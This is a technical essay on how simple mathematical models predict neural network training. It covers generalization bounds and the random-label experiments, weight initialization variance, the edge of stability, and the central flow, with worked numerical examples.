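# Predicting how neural networks train from simple models with few assumptions

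## What is being predicted, and why simple models are used

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters on examples until the function's outputs come close to the desired ones. Engineers can write down every step of training in advance, but they still learn mostly by trial and error whether a run will stay stable, how long it will take and how well the finished network will handle new data. Some researchers try to replace part of that trial and error with short calculations. They use a *simple model*, which is a mathematical description of a network or its training, with few assumptions and few fitted constants, that yields a number they can check by experiment.

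Some of these numbers are settings, such as the largest workable step size, the most efficient batch size, or the right values for a large network given those for a small one. Others are outcomes, such as the error on new data, the order in which a network learns parts of a task, how fast error falls as networks grow, and even the particular images an image generator produces.

### A network small enough to train by hand

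Take a network with two inputs, one layer of two neurons, and an output. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a nonlinearity, a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Let the inputs be 1 and 2. A neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 gets the sum −1.5 and puts out 0. A neuron with weights 1 and 0.5 gets 2 and puts out 2. If the output layer weights these two results by 3 and 2, the network's output is 3·0 + 2·2 = 4. In symbols,

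f(x; θ) = W₂ φ(W₁x),

where W₁ and W₂ hold the weights of the two layers, φ is the nonlinearity and θ stands for all six weights together. Without φ the two layers would collapse into a single weighted sum. *Width* is the number of neurons in a layer and *depth* the number of layers; both are 2 here, counting the output layer.

The *loss* measures the error. If the desired output is 5, the squared-error loss is (4 − 5)² = 1, and for a whole data set one averages such terms over the examples. *Gradient descent* lowers the loss by repeating one small move,

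θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where ∇L is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and η is the *learning rate*. Suppose only the last weight, w = 2, may change. The output is then 2w, the loss is (2w − 5)², and its slope at w = 2 is −4. With η = 0.1 the step takes w to 2.4 and the loss drops from 1 to 0.04. With η = 0.3 the step takes w to 3.2, well past the best value of 2.5, and the loss rises to 1.96. One more step brings it to 3.84.

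The largest η that works depends on the *curvature* of the loss, the rate at which its slope changes. In this example the curvature is 8 everywhere. With many parameters, the second derivatives of the loss form a matrix called the Hessian. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions in parameter space, and the largest is the *sharpness*. For instance, the loss 4a² + 0.05b² is a narrow valley with an almost level floor. Its curvature is 8 along a and 0.1 along b, so its sharpness is 8.

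Calculating the slopes on every example at every step takes a lot of computing time, so practitioners normally use a random batch of examples each time, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The batch gives a noisy estimate of the true slopes, and a batch four times as large has half the noise. Batch size, learning rate, width and depth are *hyperparameters*, which someone has to choose before training starts.

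Training lowers the loss on the training examples, but users care about *test loss*, the loss on data not used in training. For a classifier, they may care instead about *test error*, the fraction of new examples it gets wrong.

### Guarantees, and what happened to them

From the mid-1980s the dominant theory of test error was statistical learning theory, and its typical product was the generalization bound. In the simplest version, training picks one function out of a class of N functions, using m examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class then satisfies

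test error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

The inequality holds for any source of data and for whichever function training picks, but this generality makes the bound loose. A small image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters of 32 bits each belongs to a class of about 2 to the power 53 million functions. With 50,000 training images, the square root is about 19, so the theorem guarantees a test error below 1,900%. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because error can't exceed 100% anyway.

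They had subtler measures of complexity than the number of functions in the class, chiefly the VC dimension (the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way) and the Rademacher complexity (how well the class can fit random labels, on average). For neural networks, both were also far too large to give useful bounds. Even so, the forum writer LawrenceC recalled in *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026) that the mood in early 2016 was cautiously optimistic that somebody would find the sense in which practical networks are simple, and that useful bounds would follow.

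Later that year, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave a random label to every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then trained ordinary networks on these images without changing any hyperparameters. The table gives the percentage of images each network classified correctly when trained without explicit regularization (methods such as a penalty on large weights, meant to stop a network from fitting noise).

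| Network | Parameters | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Plain network, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, with about a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

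The experiment nearly measures Rademacher complexity directly, and the result was near the maximum. It also ruled out uniform stability, a measure of how much the trained function can change when one training example changes, as an explanation. That measure does not depend on the labels, so it has the same value in both runs and cannot explain why the small Inception network had a test error of 14% in one and 90% in the other. Regularization did not explain the difference either. Random cropping and a weight penalty together improved the network's test accuracy, but only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

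Zhang and colleagues did not show that networks memorize when the labels are real, or that the effect is unique to neural networks. In March 2025 Wilson, in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, showed the same behaviour in Gaussian processes, a much older statistical method, and in a polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. Zhang's experiment also did not rule out a bound that depends on the weights training actually produced, since weights trained on true labels differ from weights trained on random ones.

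Several groups took that route and derived bounds containing factors such as the distance of the final weights from their starting point, or the product of the largest amounts by which each layer can stretch its input. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how these factors change as the training set grows. They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using batches of a single example, until the networks correctly classified 99% of the training data by a wide margin. Test error fell with the number of examples m roughly as 1/m^0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times more data therefore cut the test error by a factor of about 2.7 but made the bounds nearly five times larger. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so they don't always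 worsen this way, but a theory of generalization should not depend on the batch size.

Nagarajan and Kolter traced the trouble to *uniform convergence*, the technique behind nearly all such bounds. A uniform-convergence bound is a single number that, for all but a small fraction of possible training sets, covers the gap between training and test error for every function in the class at once. Their counterexample is a linear classifier, and it is simple enough to follow with numbers. Each input has a few coordinates that carry the class signal and a very large number D of coordinates filled with random noise. After one pass of gradient descent from zero, the classifier has learned the signal and has also added up the noise of all m training examples. Its score on an example, positive when the answer is right, then breaks down as follows:

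- On a new example the signal contributes 4. The new noise has almost nothing in common with the stored noise and contributes about 32√(m/D) in either direction, which is close to 1 if D is a thousand times m. The classifier is nearly always right.
- On a training example the stored noise matches and adds 32, for a score of about 36.
- On a training example with its noise reversed in sign, the match counts against the classifier. The score is about 4 − 32 = −28, and the answer is wrong.

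The classifier therefore misclassifies every example in the noise-reversed training set, although its test error is close to zero. The reversed set is exactly as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform-convergence bound may leave out a small fraction of data sets, but it must leave out the same ones for all classifiers, and that fraction is too small to include every classifier's bad set. The bound must therefore be close to 1, even if it covers only the functions that gradient descent produces, all of which have tiny test error.

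The same thing happened in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons, trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as the training set grew, but when the experimenters moved training points to the other sphere, the network misclassified all of them.

These are constructed cases, and Nagarajan and Kolter were careful not to claim too much from them. The argument applies to two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions, though the usual one-sided alternatives were also nearly vacuous in the same examples. It does not cover networks trained with explicit regularization, and it does not rule out other techniques, such as finer notions of stability.

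Wilson goes further and denies that generalization theory ever needed rethinking. One can replace ln N in the bound above with the length of the shortest available description of the trained network, so that a network that compresses well gets a good guarantee. For the small Inception network, the bound would drop below 100% only if the description were under about 144,000 bits, which is less than a tenth of a bit per parameter. Compression on that scale is possible. One such calculation put the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 at no more than 16.6%, with 95% confidence. However, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), find that the newer appeals to simplicity still lack a theorem connecting them to generalization.

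The outcome of that dispute matters less for predicting training than one might expect, because the compression bound can be computed only after training is over. One trains the network, measures its training error and the size of the compressed file, and substitutes both into the formula. The result is an upper limit on test error, and it doesn't help in choosing a learning rate.

### From guarantees to predictions

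Some researchers have since shifted from worst-case guarantees, which can be true but far from what actually happens, to average-case predictions, which give the value to expect in a typical run. An experiment can show such a prediction to be wrong, and researchers judge simple models by the same test. Physicists take this approach to gases when they use the law PV = nRT, which gives the pressure of real gases quite accurately without anyone tracking the molecules.

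*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, April 2026, revised November 2026) turned this approach into a programme called *learning mechanics*. It describes the course of training through coarse aggregate quantities, such as loss and sharpness, and aims to make falsifiable quantitative predictions.

Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging. First, some simplified networks have exact solutions, such as those with the nonlinearities removed. Second, networks become easier to describe in certain limits, above all infinite width, where training is either lazy (internal features barely move) or rich (they change substantially). Third, a few measured quantities follow simple laws. For example, test loss falls as a power of data, model size or compute. Fourth, researchers can use theory to separate hyperparameters from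 one another and work out how one should change with another. Fifth, networks of different design often end up alike. For example, two image generators with different architectures can turn the same random noise into nearly the same picture. The measured laws and the similarities are so far mostly unexplained, and Simon and colleagues say that no existing theory reliably predicts the exponents in the scaling laws across realistic settings.

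In *Quick Paper Review* (2026), LawrenceC is less enthusiastic about the programme, arguing that so far it has mainly been used to derive results experimenters already had, with rules for scaling hyperparameters as the notable exception. LawrenceC also doubts that it addresses the puzzle of 2016. A later, more favourable essay, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, credits the theory of very wide networks with cumulative progress and confirmed predictions, but finds nothing in it that answers Zhang or Nagarajan and Kolter. That seems fair for networks whose features change during training, but for lazy networks, theorists can calculate the average test error itself.

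Whoever trains a neural network has the exact formulas for the network, the loss, the update rule and the random starting weights, and can record every weight at every step. Simon and colleagues see complexity as the obstacle to understanding training, because hundreds of billions of parameters interact over a long run on trillions of words or word fragments, and a complete record would explain very little. *A Quickstart Guide to Learning Mechanics* (2025) argues that there are too many variables for one simple theory to cover. It recommends asking questions narrow enough to answer and accepting that, for now, the answers will not fit together into a single theory.

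A simple model is an attempt at one such answer. Much of the theory of neural networks is far heavier:

- *Tensor Programs*, the framework behind Yang and Hu's *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), expresses the whole of training in a formal language and derives its infinite-width limit from a "Master Theorem", whose proof in *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) takes up more than twenty-five pages.
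- *Dynamical mean-field theory*, which Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, worked out for wide networks, averages over all possible starting weights with path integrals from physics to obtain equations for how the network's internal representations evolve.
- *Singular learning theory*, founded by Sumio Watanabe, studies an idealized Bayesian learner through the geometry of the loss, in the hope of relating data to a model's internal structure and its generalization, as Jesse Hoogland described it in the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025).

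A simple model can give the same result as a more elaborate theory. The best-known practical result of Tensor Programs is a rule for adjusting learning rates and starting weights as networks get wider. *Quick Paper Review* points out that one can also derive this rule heuristically from a toy model.

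## How to build a simple model and test it

Anyone who wants a simple model that others can trust has to do roughly the following, in this order:

1. Choose an aggregate quantity to predict, such as the loss, the sharpness or the average size of the signals in a layer. Averages over many neurons or examples often follow simple laws, and single weights rarely do.
2. Choose a simplification that makes the quantity easy to calculate.
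3. List every assumption, and every constant that has to come from a measurement.
4. Write the prediction down before running the experiment.
5. Compare it with a fitted curve, and with a trivial baseline such as the setting everyone already uses.
6. Change one condition at a time until the prediction fails.

Machine learning researchers don't consistently write down their predictions before running experiments. In *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, Forde and Paganini (2019) listed forming and testing hypotheses, and estimating uncertainty, among the practices the field was missing. Ferenc Huszár, quoted in *Ways of knowing in computer science and statistics* (2018), compared getting a method to work on a dataset to a very weak statistical test, because researchers adjust hyperparameters by hand, run many experiments and report the best.

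Theorists can fool themselves by choosing assumptions after seeing the measured curve. They can try five sets of assumptions and publish the one that matches. The published model then has no fitted constants, but its assumptions were chosen to fit the curve.

### Ways to simplify

Most simple models use one or more of five simplifications. The network f(x) = abx, with one weight in each of two layers, is enough to illustrate the first two.

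- *Make the network linear in its inputs.* Without nonlinearities, a network is just a product of weight matrices applied to x. Training it is still a nonlinear process because the weights multiply one another. In abx, doubling both weights quadruples the output.
- *Make the network linear in its parameters.* One replaces the network by its tangent at the starting weights θ₀, which is f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀). From a = b = 1, the function abx becomes (a + b − 1)x. If training moves both weights to 1.1, the true factor is 1.21 and the approximation gives 1.2. If training moves both to 2, the true factor is 4 and the approximation gives 3.
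- *Take a size to infinity.* An average over N neurons fluctuates by an amount proportional to 1/√N, so in a very wide layer one can replace it by its expected value. Many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis, and say that nobody has yet proved it or even made it precise.
- *Keep only how terms scale.* One drops the constants and asks which power of the width each term grows with. A sum of 10,000 terms of size 1 is about 100 if their signs are random and 10,000 if their signs agree, and sometimes that difference is all one needs.
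- *Replace the data by a few measured statistics.* For example, one can describe a set of images by how much they vary along each of their main directions. Which statistics are enough for natural data is an open question.

### A worked example: the size of the starting weights

Before training, an engineer has to choose how large the network's random initial weights should be. A suitable aggregate quantity is q, the average squared value of the neurons in a layer. The first simplification is to leave out the nonlinearities.

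Let every layer have n neurons, and let every weight be an independent random number with mean zero and variance c/n. A neuron in the next layer computes

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Squaring this sum gives n terms of the form wⱼ²xⱼ², plus cross terms such as w₁w₂x₁x₂. The cross terms average to zero because the weights are independent and have mean zero. The other n terms add up to n · (c/n) · q = cq on average, so each layer multiplies q by c, and L layers multiply it by cᴸ.

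After 50 layers, the squared signal is unchanged on average for c = 1, about 10¹⁵ times larger for c = 2, and about 10⁻¹⁵ of its original size for c = 0.5. A similar calculation gives the same factors for the slopes of the loss, which are computed layer by layer from the output back to the input. The early layers of a deep network therefore get almost no correction if c is too small and a huge one if c is too large.

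Adding a ReLU changes the critical value to c = 2. The sum y is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU turns negative values into zeros, which halves the average square. Each layer therefore multiplies q by c/2.

The model has three assumptions: the weights are independent and symmetric around zero, the network has no other starting parameters, and a single network behaves like the average over many. It has no fitted constants.

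He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, derived this rule, with c = 2, for ReLU networks. A common rule at the time used c = 1, based on the linear calculation. They compared the two on ImageNet. In a 22-layer network both settings trained, although c = 2 started reducing the error earlier. In a 30-layer network c = 2 trained, while c = 1 stalled completely, with vanishing slopes. According to the formula, c = 1 leaves about one part in four million of the squared signal after 22 layers and one part in a billion after 30. The model correctly predicts which setting fails in deep networks, but not the depth at which the failure begins. It also doesn't predict a better final result from c = 2 when both settings work, and in a 14-layer network the final errors were almost the same (33.82% with c = 2 and 33.90% with c = 1).

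In *How to Start Training*, Hanin and Rolnick (2018) tested a wider range of variances in ReLU networks as wide as they were deep. The signal kept its size only at c = 2. Two popular software libraries, Keras and PyTorch, offered a setting meant to give c = 2, but they drew the weights from a bell curve cut off at two standard deviations, which lowers the variance by about 23%. By the formula, 50 layers then reduce the squared signal to about three millionths of its original size, and Hanin and Rolnick measured a drastic decay. With the correct variance, a 100-layer network reached 20% accuracy on handwritten digits in less time than a 10-layer one.

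On a logarithmic scale, signal size against depth is a straight line, and the model gives its slope for every setting in advance, as ln(c/2). A curve fit could also find these slopes, but it would need measurements at each setting.

#### Where it breaks

The calculation of the average holds at any width, but the assumption that a single network behaves like the average is weak. Suppose the squared signal starts at 1 and each layer multiplies it by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average over many networks stays at 1 because a few networks have large signals, but a typical network loses 1% every two layers. Caesar (2026) gives the size of this effect in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*. The typical squared signal is multiplied by e^(−1/N) per layer in a linear network of width N at c = 1, and by e^(−2.5/N) in a ReLU network at c = 2. After 96 layers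 of width 64, 22% of it remains in the linear network and 2.4% in the ReLU network.

Hanin and Rolnick proved that the fluctuations in a ReLU network grow exponentially with the sum of 1/width over its hidden layers. They then trained networks of five shapes. Three had equal numbers of layers of width 30 and width 10, in different orders, and the other two had constant widths of 15 and 20. Since 1/30 + 1/10 = 1/15 + 1/15, the first four shapes have the same sum at any given depth, and they started learning at similar speeds. The networks of width 20 have a smaller sum and started faster. The results for all five shapes nearly coincided when plotted against this sum instead of depth.

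Caesar's experiments with correcting the starting weights for finite width show why the choice of baseline matters. Caesar trained a hundred networks per rule on handwritten digits, each with 96 layers of width 64 and the smooth nonlinearity tanh. Average accuracy was 71.3% with the standard rule (c = 1), 90.3% with Caesar's corrected rule, and 89.3% with the same rule without the correction. The difference between the last two is smaller than its standard error. As Caesar points out, most of the improvement over the standard rule came from how strongly nonlinear the new rule makes the network and how it scales the first layer.

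With tanh, the original model needs a new critical value and must also track how similar two inputs remain. Because tanh levels off at −1 and 1, the signal can't grow without limit, but a deep network can still lose information about how similar the inputs were. Either nearly all inputs become alike or nearby inputs become unrelated, and the boundary between these cases is called the edge of chaos. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, calculated a depth scale ξ for this loss. For instance, if each layer shrinks a small difference between inputs to 0.9 of its size, ξ is 1/|ln 0.9|, or about 9.5 layers.

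Schoenholz and colleagues expected networks to train only when their depth was not much greater than ξ. To check, they trained networks of 10 to 300 layers with c between 1 and 4, on two datasets and with two training algorithms. The depth limit was close to 6ξ throughout, which would be 57 layers in the example. They had predicted how the limit changes with the weight variance, but they took the factor of 6 from the data and had no explanation for it.

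They also calculated that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, removes the edge of chaos, so no choice of weights allows unlimited depth. In the experiments, switching off even 1% of the neurons limited networks to about 100 layers.

Hanin and Rolnick proved that in networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, the fluctuations stay under control whenever the average does. In practice, ReLU networks rely on skip connections and on normalization layers, which rescale the signals, so the starting weights matter less than they did in 2015.

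### For and against few assumptions

When a model with few assumptions fails, one can usually find out why. When the rule c = 1 failed at 30 layers, the one obvious possible cause was the missing nonlinearity. When c = 2 failed in narrow networks, the suspected cause was the assumption that a single network behaves like the average. If a model has twenty assumptions, any of them could be the cause, and one can often adjust something to fit the result without finding out which assumption was wrong.

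A model with few fitted constants also has little room to fit noise. If a result holds across networks of different design, as the rule for digit classifiers of five shapes did, the details that differ between them probably don't matter much. Simon and colleagues argue this more generally from the similarities among trained networks, though they admit that how similar two networks' internal representations appear depends heavily on the measure used. Some details, such as skip connections, do matter.

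The main objection is that a model can match a curve even if its mechanism is wrong. Theorists have explained the power laws in test loss by the geometry of the data, by the way networks pack many features into few neurons, and by power laws already present in the task. All three explanations lead to a power law, so observing one is not enough to choose between them. Even a model with an assumption known to be false can predict well. Formulas for convex losses, which have a single valley, work surprisingly well for learning-rate schedules in networks whose losses are not convex.

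Critics can also object that the models are simple because their builders picked easy questions. This is partly true of the example above, because the weights before training are independent random numbers, which makes the network about as easy to analyze as it ever is. *Quick Paper Review* raises the same objection to learning mechanics as a whole, which does not try to work out the algorithm that a particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues agree that this is a job for other kinds of research, which they compare to biology and psychology, while comparing their own programme to physics.

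They want the finished theory to cover much more than any one simple model does. They list seven properties it should have, and the model of starting weights has most of them within its narrow range.

| Desideratum | What it requires | The model of starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | Starts from a basic description of training; any temporary assumptions get an explanation eventually | Yes, it starts from the random weights themselves |
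| Mathematical | Makes unambiguous quantitative statements | Yes |
| Predictive | Has the support of simple, repeatable measurements | Yes for signal size, only roughly for whether a network trains |
| Comprehensive | Covers training, internal representations and final weights in one picture | No, it ends where training begins |
| Intuitive | Gives simple insight in preference to technical complexity | Yes |
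| Useful | Reduces tuning, helps with the design of datasets, supports safety work | Yes for tuning, mostly in networks without normalization or skip connections |
| Humble | States where it breaks down | Yes, for narrow networks and other nonlinearities |

### Is it mostly retrodiction?

In *Quick Paper Review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, LawrenceC objected that learning mechanics is mainly *retrodiction*, the derivation of known results. Retrodiction is weaker evidence than prediction because a theorist who knows the answer can keep changing the assumptions until the model gives that answer. Retrodiction is still a test if the model has no constants to adjust.

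The same formula can retrodict a known result and predict a new one. Before 2015, the builders of the VGG image classifiers had found that their deeper networks stalled when all weights started with a standard deviation of 0.01. He and colleagues explained this by calculating that one ten-layer VGG network needed standard deviations between 0.021 and 0.059, and that 0.01 made the slopes about 17,000 times too small by the time they reached the second layer. The success of c = 2 at 30 layers was the new result. *Neural networks* (2023) describes how theorists later trained networks of 10,000 layers without normalization by choosing starting weights that preserve a signal in every direction, not only on average.

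The main results on the other prediction tasks divide as follows, going by whether the derivation or the observation came first:

- *Derived in advance:* the test error of lazy networks; the transfer of learning rates between widths under the maximal update parametrization (μP), the rule for wider networks that came out of Tensor Programs; the order of learning in networks without nonlinearities; the individual images that small diffusion models generate.
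- *Derived afterwards:* the levelling-off of sharpness near 2/η; the rule that learning rate and batch size should grow together; the effect of learning-rate schedules; the features that networks learn in modular arithmetic.
- *Fitted:* the scaling exponents of large language models; the constants in the trade-off between training time and computing cost that sets the batch size.

LawrenceC's charge therefore holds for a good part of the field, but "mainly" is too strong. Some entries also changed category over time. For example, experimenters discovered how sharpness behaves before anyone could explain it, but the explanation led to equations for the whole smoothed course of training, and these equations closely matched new measurements.

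LawrenceC also complains that engineers who build large language models do not find the theory useful, citing conversations with some of them. Simon and colleagues answer this sort of criticism by pointing to scaling laws, rules for hyperparameters, new training algorithms and methods for tracing a model's outputs to its training data. The scaling laws are a poor example, since they are fitted curves. In *The point of deep learning theory (and this blog)*, on the blog Under the Assumptions, a researcher who works on such theory expects to find some cases where theory guided practice and others where it mostly organized what practitioners already knew.

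A commenter on the review defended the theory, writing that most of its successes are coarse results about signals, such as the edge of chaos, but that these still confirm that people have the right basic picture of a network. LawrenceC replied that one can get such results with hardly any mathematics. LawrenceC added that toy models of superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has neurons, have arguably achieved more than all of deep learning theory, and that at least one leading AI company uses methods derived from them in its products. This is a fairly good reason to prefer simple models to elaborate theory.

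## Predicting sharpness and the stable learning rate

For a loss with one parameter and constant curvature S, ½Sx², one can calculate the largest workable learning rate exactly. The slope at x is Sx, so one step of gradient descent turns x into

x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x.

Each step multiplies x, the signed distance from the minimum, by 1 − ηS. With S = 50 and η = 0.03, the factor is −0.5, so x changes sign and halves in size at every step. With η = 0.05, the factor is −1.5, and x goes from 1 to −1.5, 2.25, −3.4 and so on, growing without limit. The steps change from shrinking x to growing it when the factor passes −1, which happens at S = 2/η. For S = 50, the largest stable learning rate is therefore 0.04.

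A quadratic loss with many parameters splits into separate problems of this kind, one for each eigenvector of the Hessian, and the sharpest direction determines the largest stable learning rate. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with curvatures 20 and 1. Gradient descent converges in both directions at η = 0.09, but at η = 0.11 it diverges in the sharp direction while still converging in the flat one.

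This model has one assumption and no fitted constants. It doesn't describe neural networks exactly, because their sharpness changes during training. If it did, an engineer could measure the sharpness before training and pick a learning rate just below 2 divided by that number.

### What real networks do

Cohen and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at each step and so has no sampling noise. One network, with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, learned to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With η = 0.01, the threshold 2/η is 200. The sharpness climbed to 200, a rise they call *progressive sharpening*. Just past the threshold, the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, as the quadratic model predicts. After about 215 steps the swings were large enough to make the loss jump.

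According to the quadratic model, the run should then have diverged. Instead, the sharpness stayed at 200 or just above for the rest of training, and the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer stretches. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the *edge of stability*.

The learning rate sets the height of the plateau. In another run, they trained at η = 2/200 and cut the learning rate to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately started rising again and continued until it reached the new threshold. They saw the same pattern in eleven small networks with different layers and nonlinearities, in a Transformer (the architecture behind large language models) trained on text, and in three standard image classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10.

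With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, however, the sharpness tends to drop at the end of training, because this loss flattens out once the network's predictions are confident. Progressive sharpening is also weaker in shallow networks, in wide networks and on easy tasks. It disappears in the lazy limit of infinite width, where the Hessian hardly changes during training.

The quadratic model also gives thresholds for gradient descent with momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. Momentum has two common versions.

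| Method | Threshold for the sharpness | With η = 0.01 and β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2/η | 200 |
| Polyak momentum | (2 + 2β)/η | 380 |
| Nesterov momentum | (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) | 136 |

In experiments at several values of β, the sharpness rose to the calculated threshold each time and levelled off there. This is good evidence that the threshold stops the rise, since the formulas come from the quadratic model alone and give thresholds that differ by a factor of almost three.

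Staying below the threshold throughout training is possible but very slow. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG image classifier with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To keep training stable throughout, the learning rate would have to be below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, the same network finished in 329 steps. That learning rate is below 2/6.3 ≈ 0.32, so training began stably and reached the edge of stability later.

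An older rule of thumb sets η to 1 divided by the current sharpness, which on a quadratic guarantees that the loss falls at every step. Cohen and colleagues found that this did much worse than keeping η fixed at 1 divided by the initial sharpness. The quadratic model correctly predicts where the sharpness stops, but it wrongly predicts that crossing the threshold ruins the run. Engineers who relied on that second prediction would train far too slowly.

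Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Jastrzębski and colleagues more or less conjectured the plateau in 2020, based on small-batch experiments, but did not test the full-batch case. Neither group could explain what keeps the weights from diverging.

### Why the oscillation stays bounded

A loss that is not quadratic can stop the swings from growing. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, analyze the one-parameter loss ½Sw² − ¼Qw⁴. With S = 50, Q = 1 and a learning rate of η = 0.05, gradient descent on the quadratic part alone would diverge. On the full loss, starting from w = 1, it goes to −1.45, 2.02, −2.62, 3.03, −3.15 and 3.16, then alternates between −3.16 and 3.16. Away from the minimum, the full loss is less steep than its quadratic part, and the swings stop growing where the slope is 2/η = 40 times the distance from the minimum.

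The swings in this example stay bounded but make no progress, because there are no other parameters to move. A network has other parameters, which can move to where the valley is wider. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that the oscillation pushes them there. Their derivation starts when the sharpness S reaches 2/η. Let x be the displacement along the sharpest direction and y the excess sharpness, S − 2/η.

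1. *Sharpness rises.* An ordinary step moves the parameters by −η∇L. This changes the sharpness by ηα, where α = −∇L·∇S measures how strongly moving downhill increases the sharpness. The model assumes that α is positive.
2. *The oscillation grows.* Along the sharpest direction the quadratic model still applies, now with curvature 2/η + y. Each step multiplies x by 1 − η(2/η + y), which is −(1 + ηy).
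3. *The oscillation lowers the sharpness.* A displacement of x adds about ½Sx² to the loss. Since S depends on the other parameters, this extra loss has a slope with respect to them, equal to ½x²∇S. Gradient descent follows that slope downhill too, which changes the sharpness by −½ηβx², where β now stands for the squared length of ∇S.

The slope in the last step involves a third derivative of the loss, since S is already a second derivative. The usual analysis stops at second order and so misses it. Putting the three effects together gives a system with two variables:

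x ← −(1 + ηy)x

y ← y + η(α − ½βx²)

For example, let η = 0.01, α = 10 and β = 20,000. While x is tiny, the sharpness rises by 0.1 per step. At a sharpness of 205, x grows by 5% per step, or more than elevenfold in 50 steps. Once x reaches 0.1, the oscillation lowers the sharpness by 1 per step, ten times as fast as it was rising. The sharpness soon falls below 200, the swings shrink, and the sharpness starts to rise again. The two effects balance when x² = 2α/β = 0.001, so that x swings about 0.03 to either side.

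The same equations, up to a change of variables, describe predators and prey. With constant α and β the cycle repeats forever, but in Damian and colleagues' experiments it settled to the balance point after a few rounds. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a two-layer Transformer on classifying sentences by sentiment. A version of the equations that used values of α and β measured during training closely matched the loss and the sharpness throughout.

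They also found that training in all the other directions follows, to a good approximation, the path of a method that moves downhill while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The loss falls steadily along that path, so the real loss falls too, apart from a bounded contribution from the swings.

The derivation assumes that only one direction reaches the threshold. In practice, several reach it one after another, and the motion then looks much more chaotic. With the logistic loss, fourth derivatives also mattered, so Damian and colleagues needed an extended version of the equations.

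Self-stabilization can also fail if the initial sharpness is far above 2/η, because the weights may diverge before the sharpness falls. Damian and colleagues suggest this is one reason *warmup*, the practice of raising the learning rate gradually at the start, allows higher learning rates. Each small increase lowers the sharpness a little, which allows the next increase.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, pointed out that gradient descent on simpler problems, such as factoring a matrix, can also converge from a starting point where the sharpness is above 2/η. Unlike in neural networks, though, the final sharpness is often well below 2/η. They constructed a simple function on which the final sharpness is just below 2/η, and explained why with a proof that covers a large region of starting points.

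### The central flow

The single swings are hard to follow when several directions oscillate at once. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore predict only the smoothed path of the weights. Over many swings x averages to zero, but x² averages to some positive variance σ². The average slope is then ∇L + ½σ²∇S, and the smoothed weights w follow the equation

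dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S).

This is the *central flow*. Without the last term, which penalizes sharpness, it would be *gradient flow*, the smooth path that gradient descent follows when its steps are very small. Only one value of the penalty's strength σ² keeps the sharpness at 2/η, namely 2α/β, the same value as at the balance point of the two-variable system. When the sharpness is below 2/η, σ² is zero.

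If several directions have reached the threshold, a covariance matrix replaces σ². Three conditions determine it: no curvature may rise above 2/η, only directions at the threshold may oscillate, and no variance may be negative.

Cohen and colleagues thus assume the plateau when they derive the central flow, so the plateau is not evidence for the flow. The evidence comes from the flow's other predictions, which include the path of the weights, the size of the oscillations and the smoothed training loss. The oscillations add σ²/η to the loss, which is 0.1 in the numerical example above.

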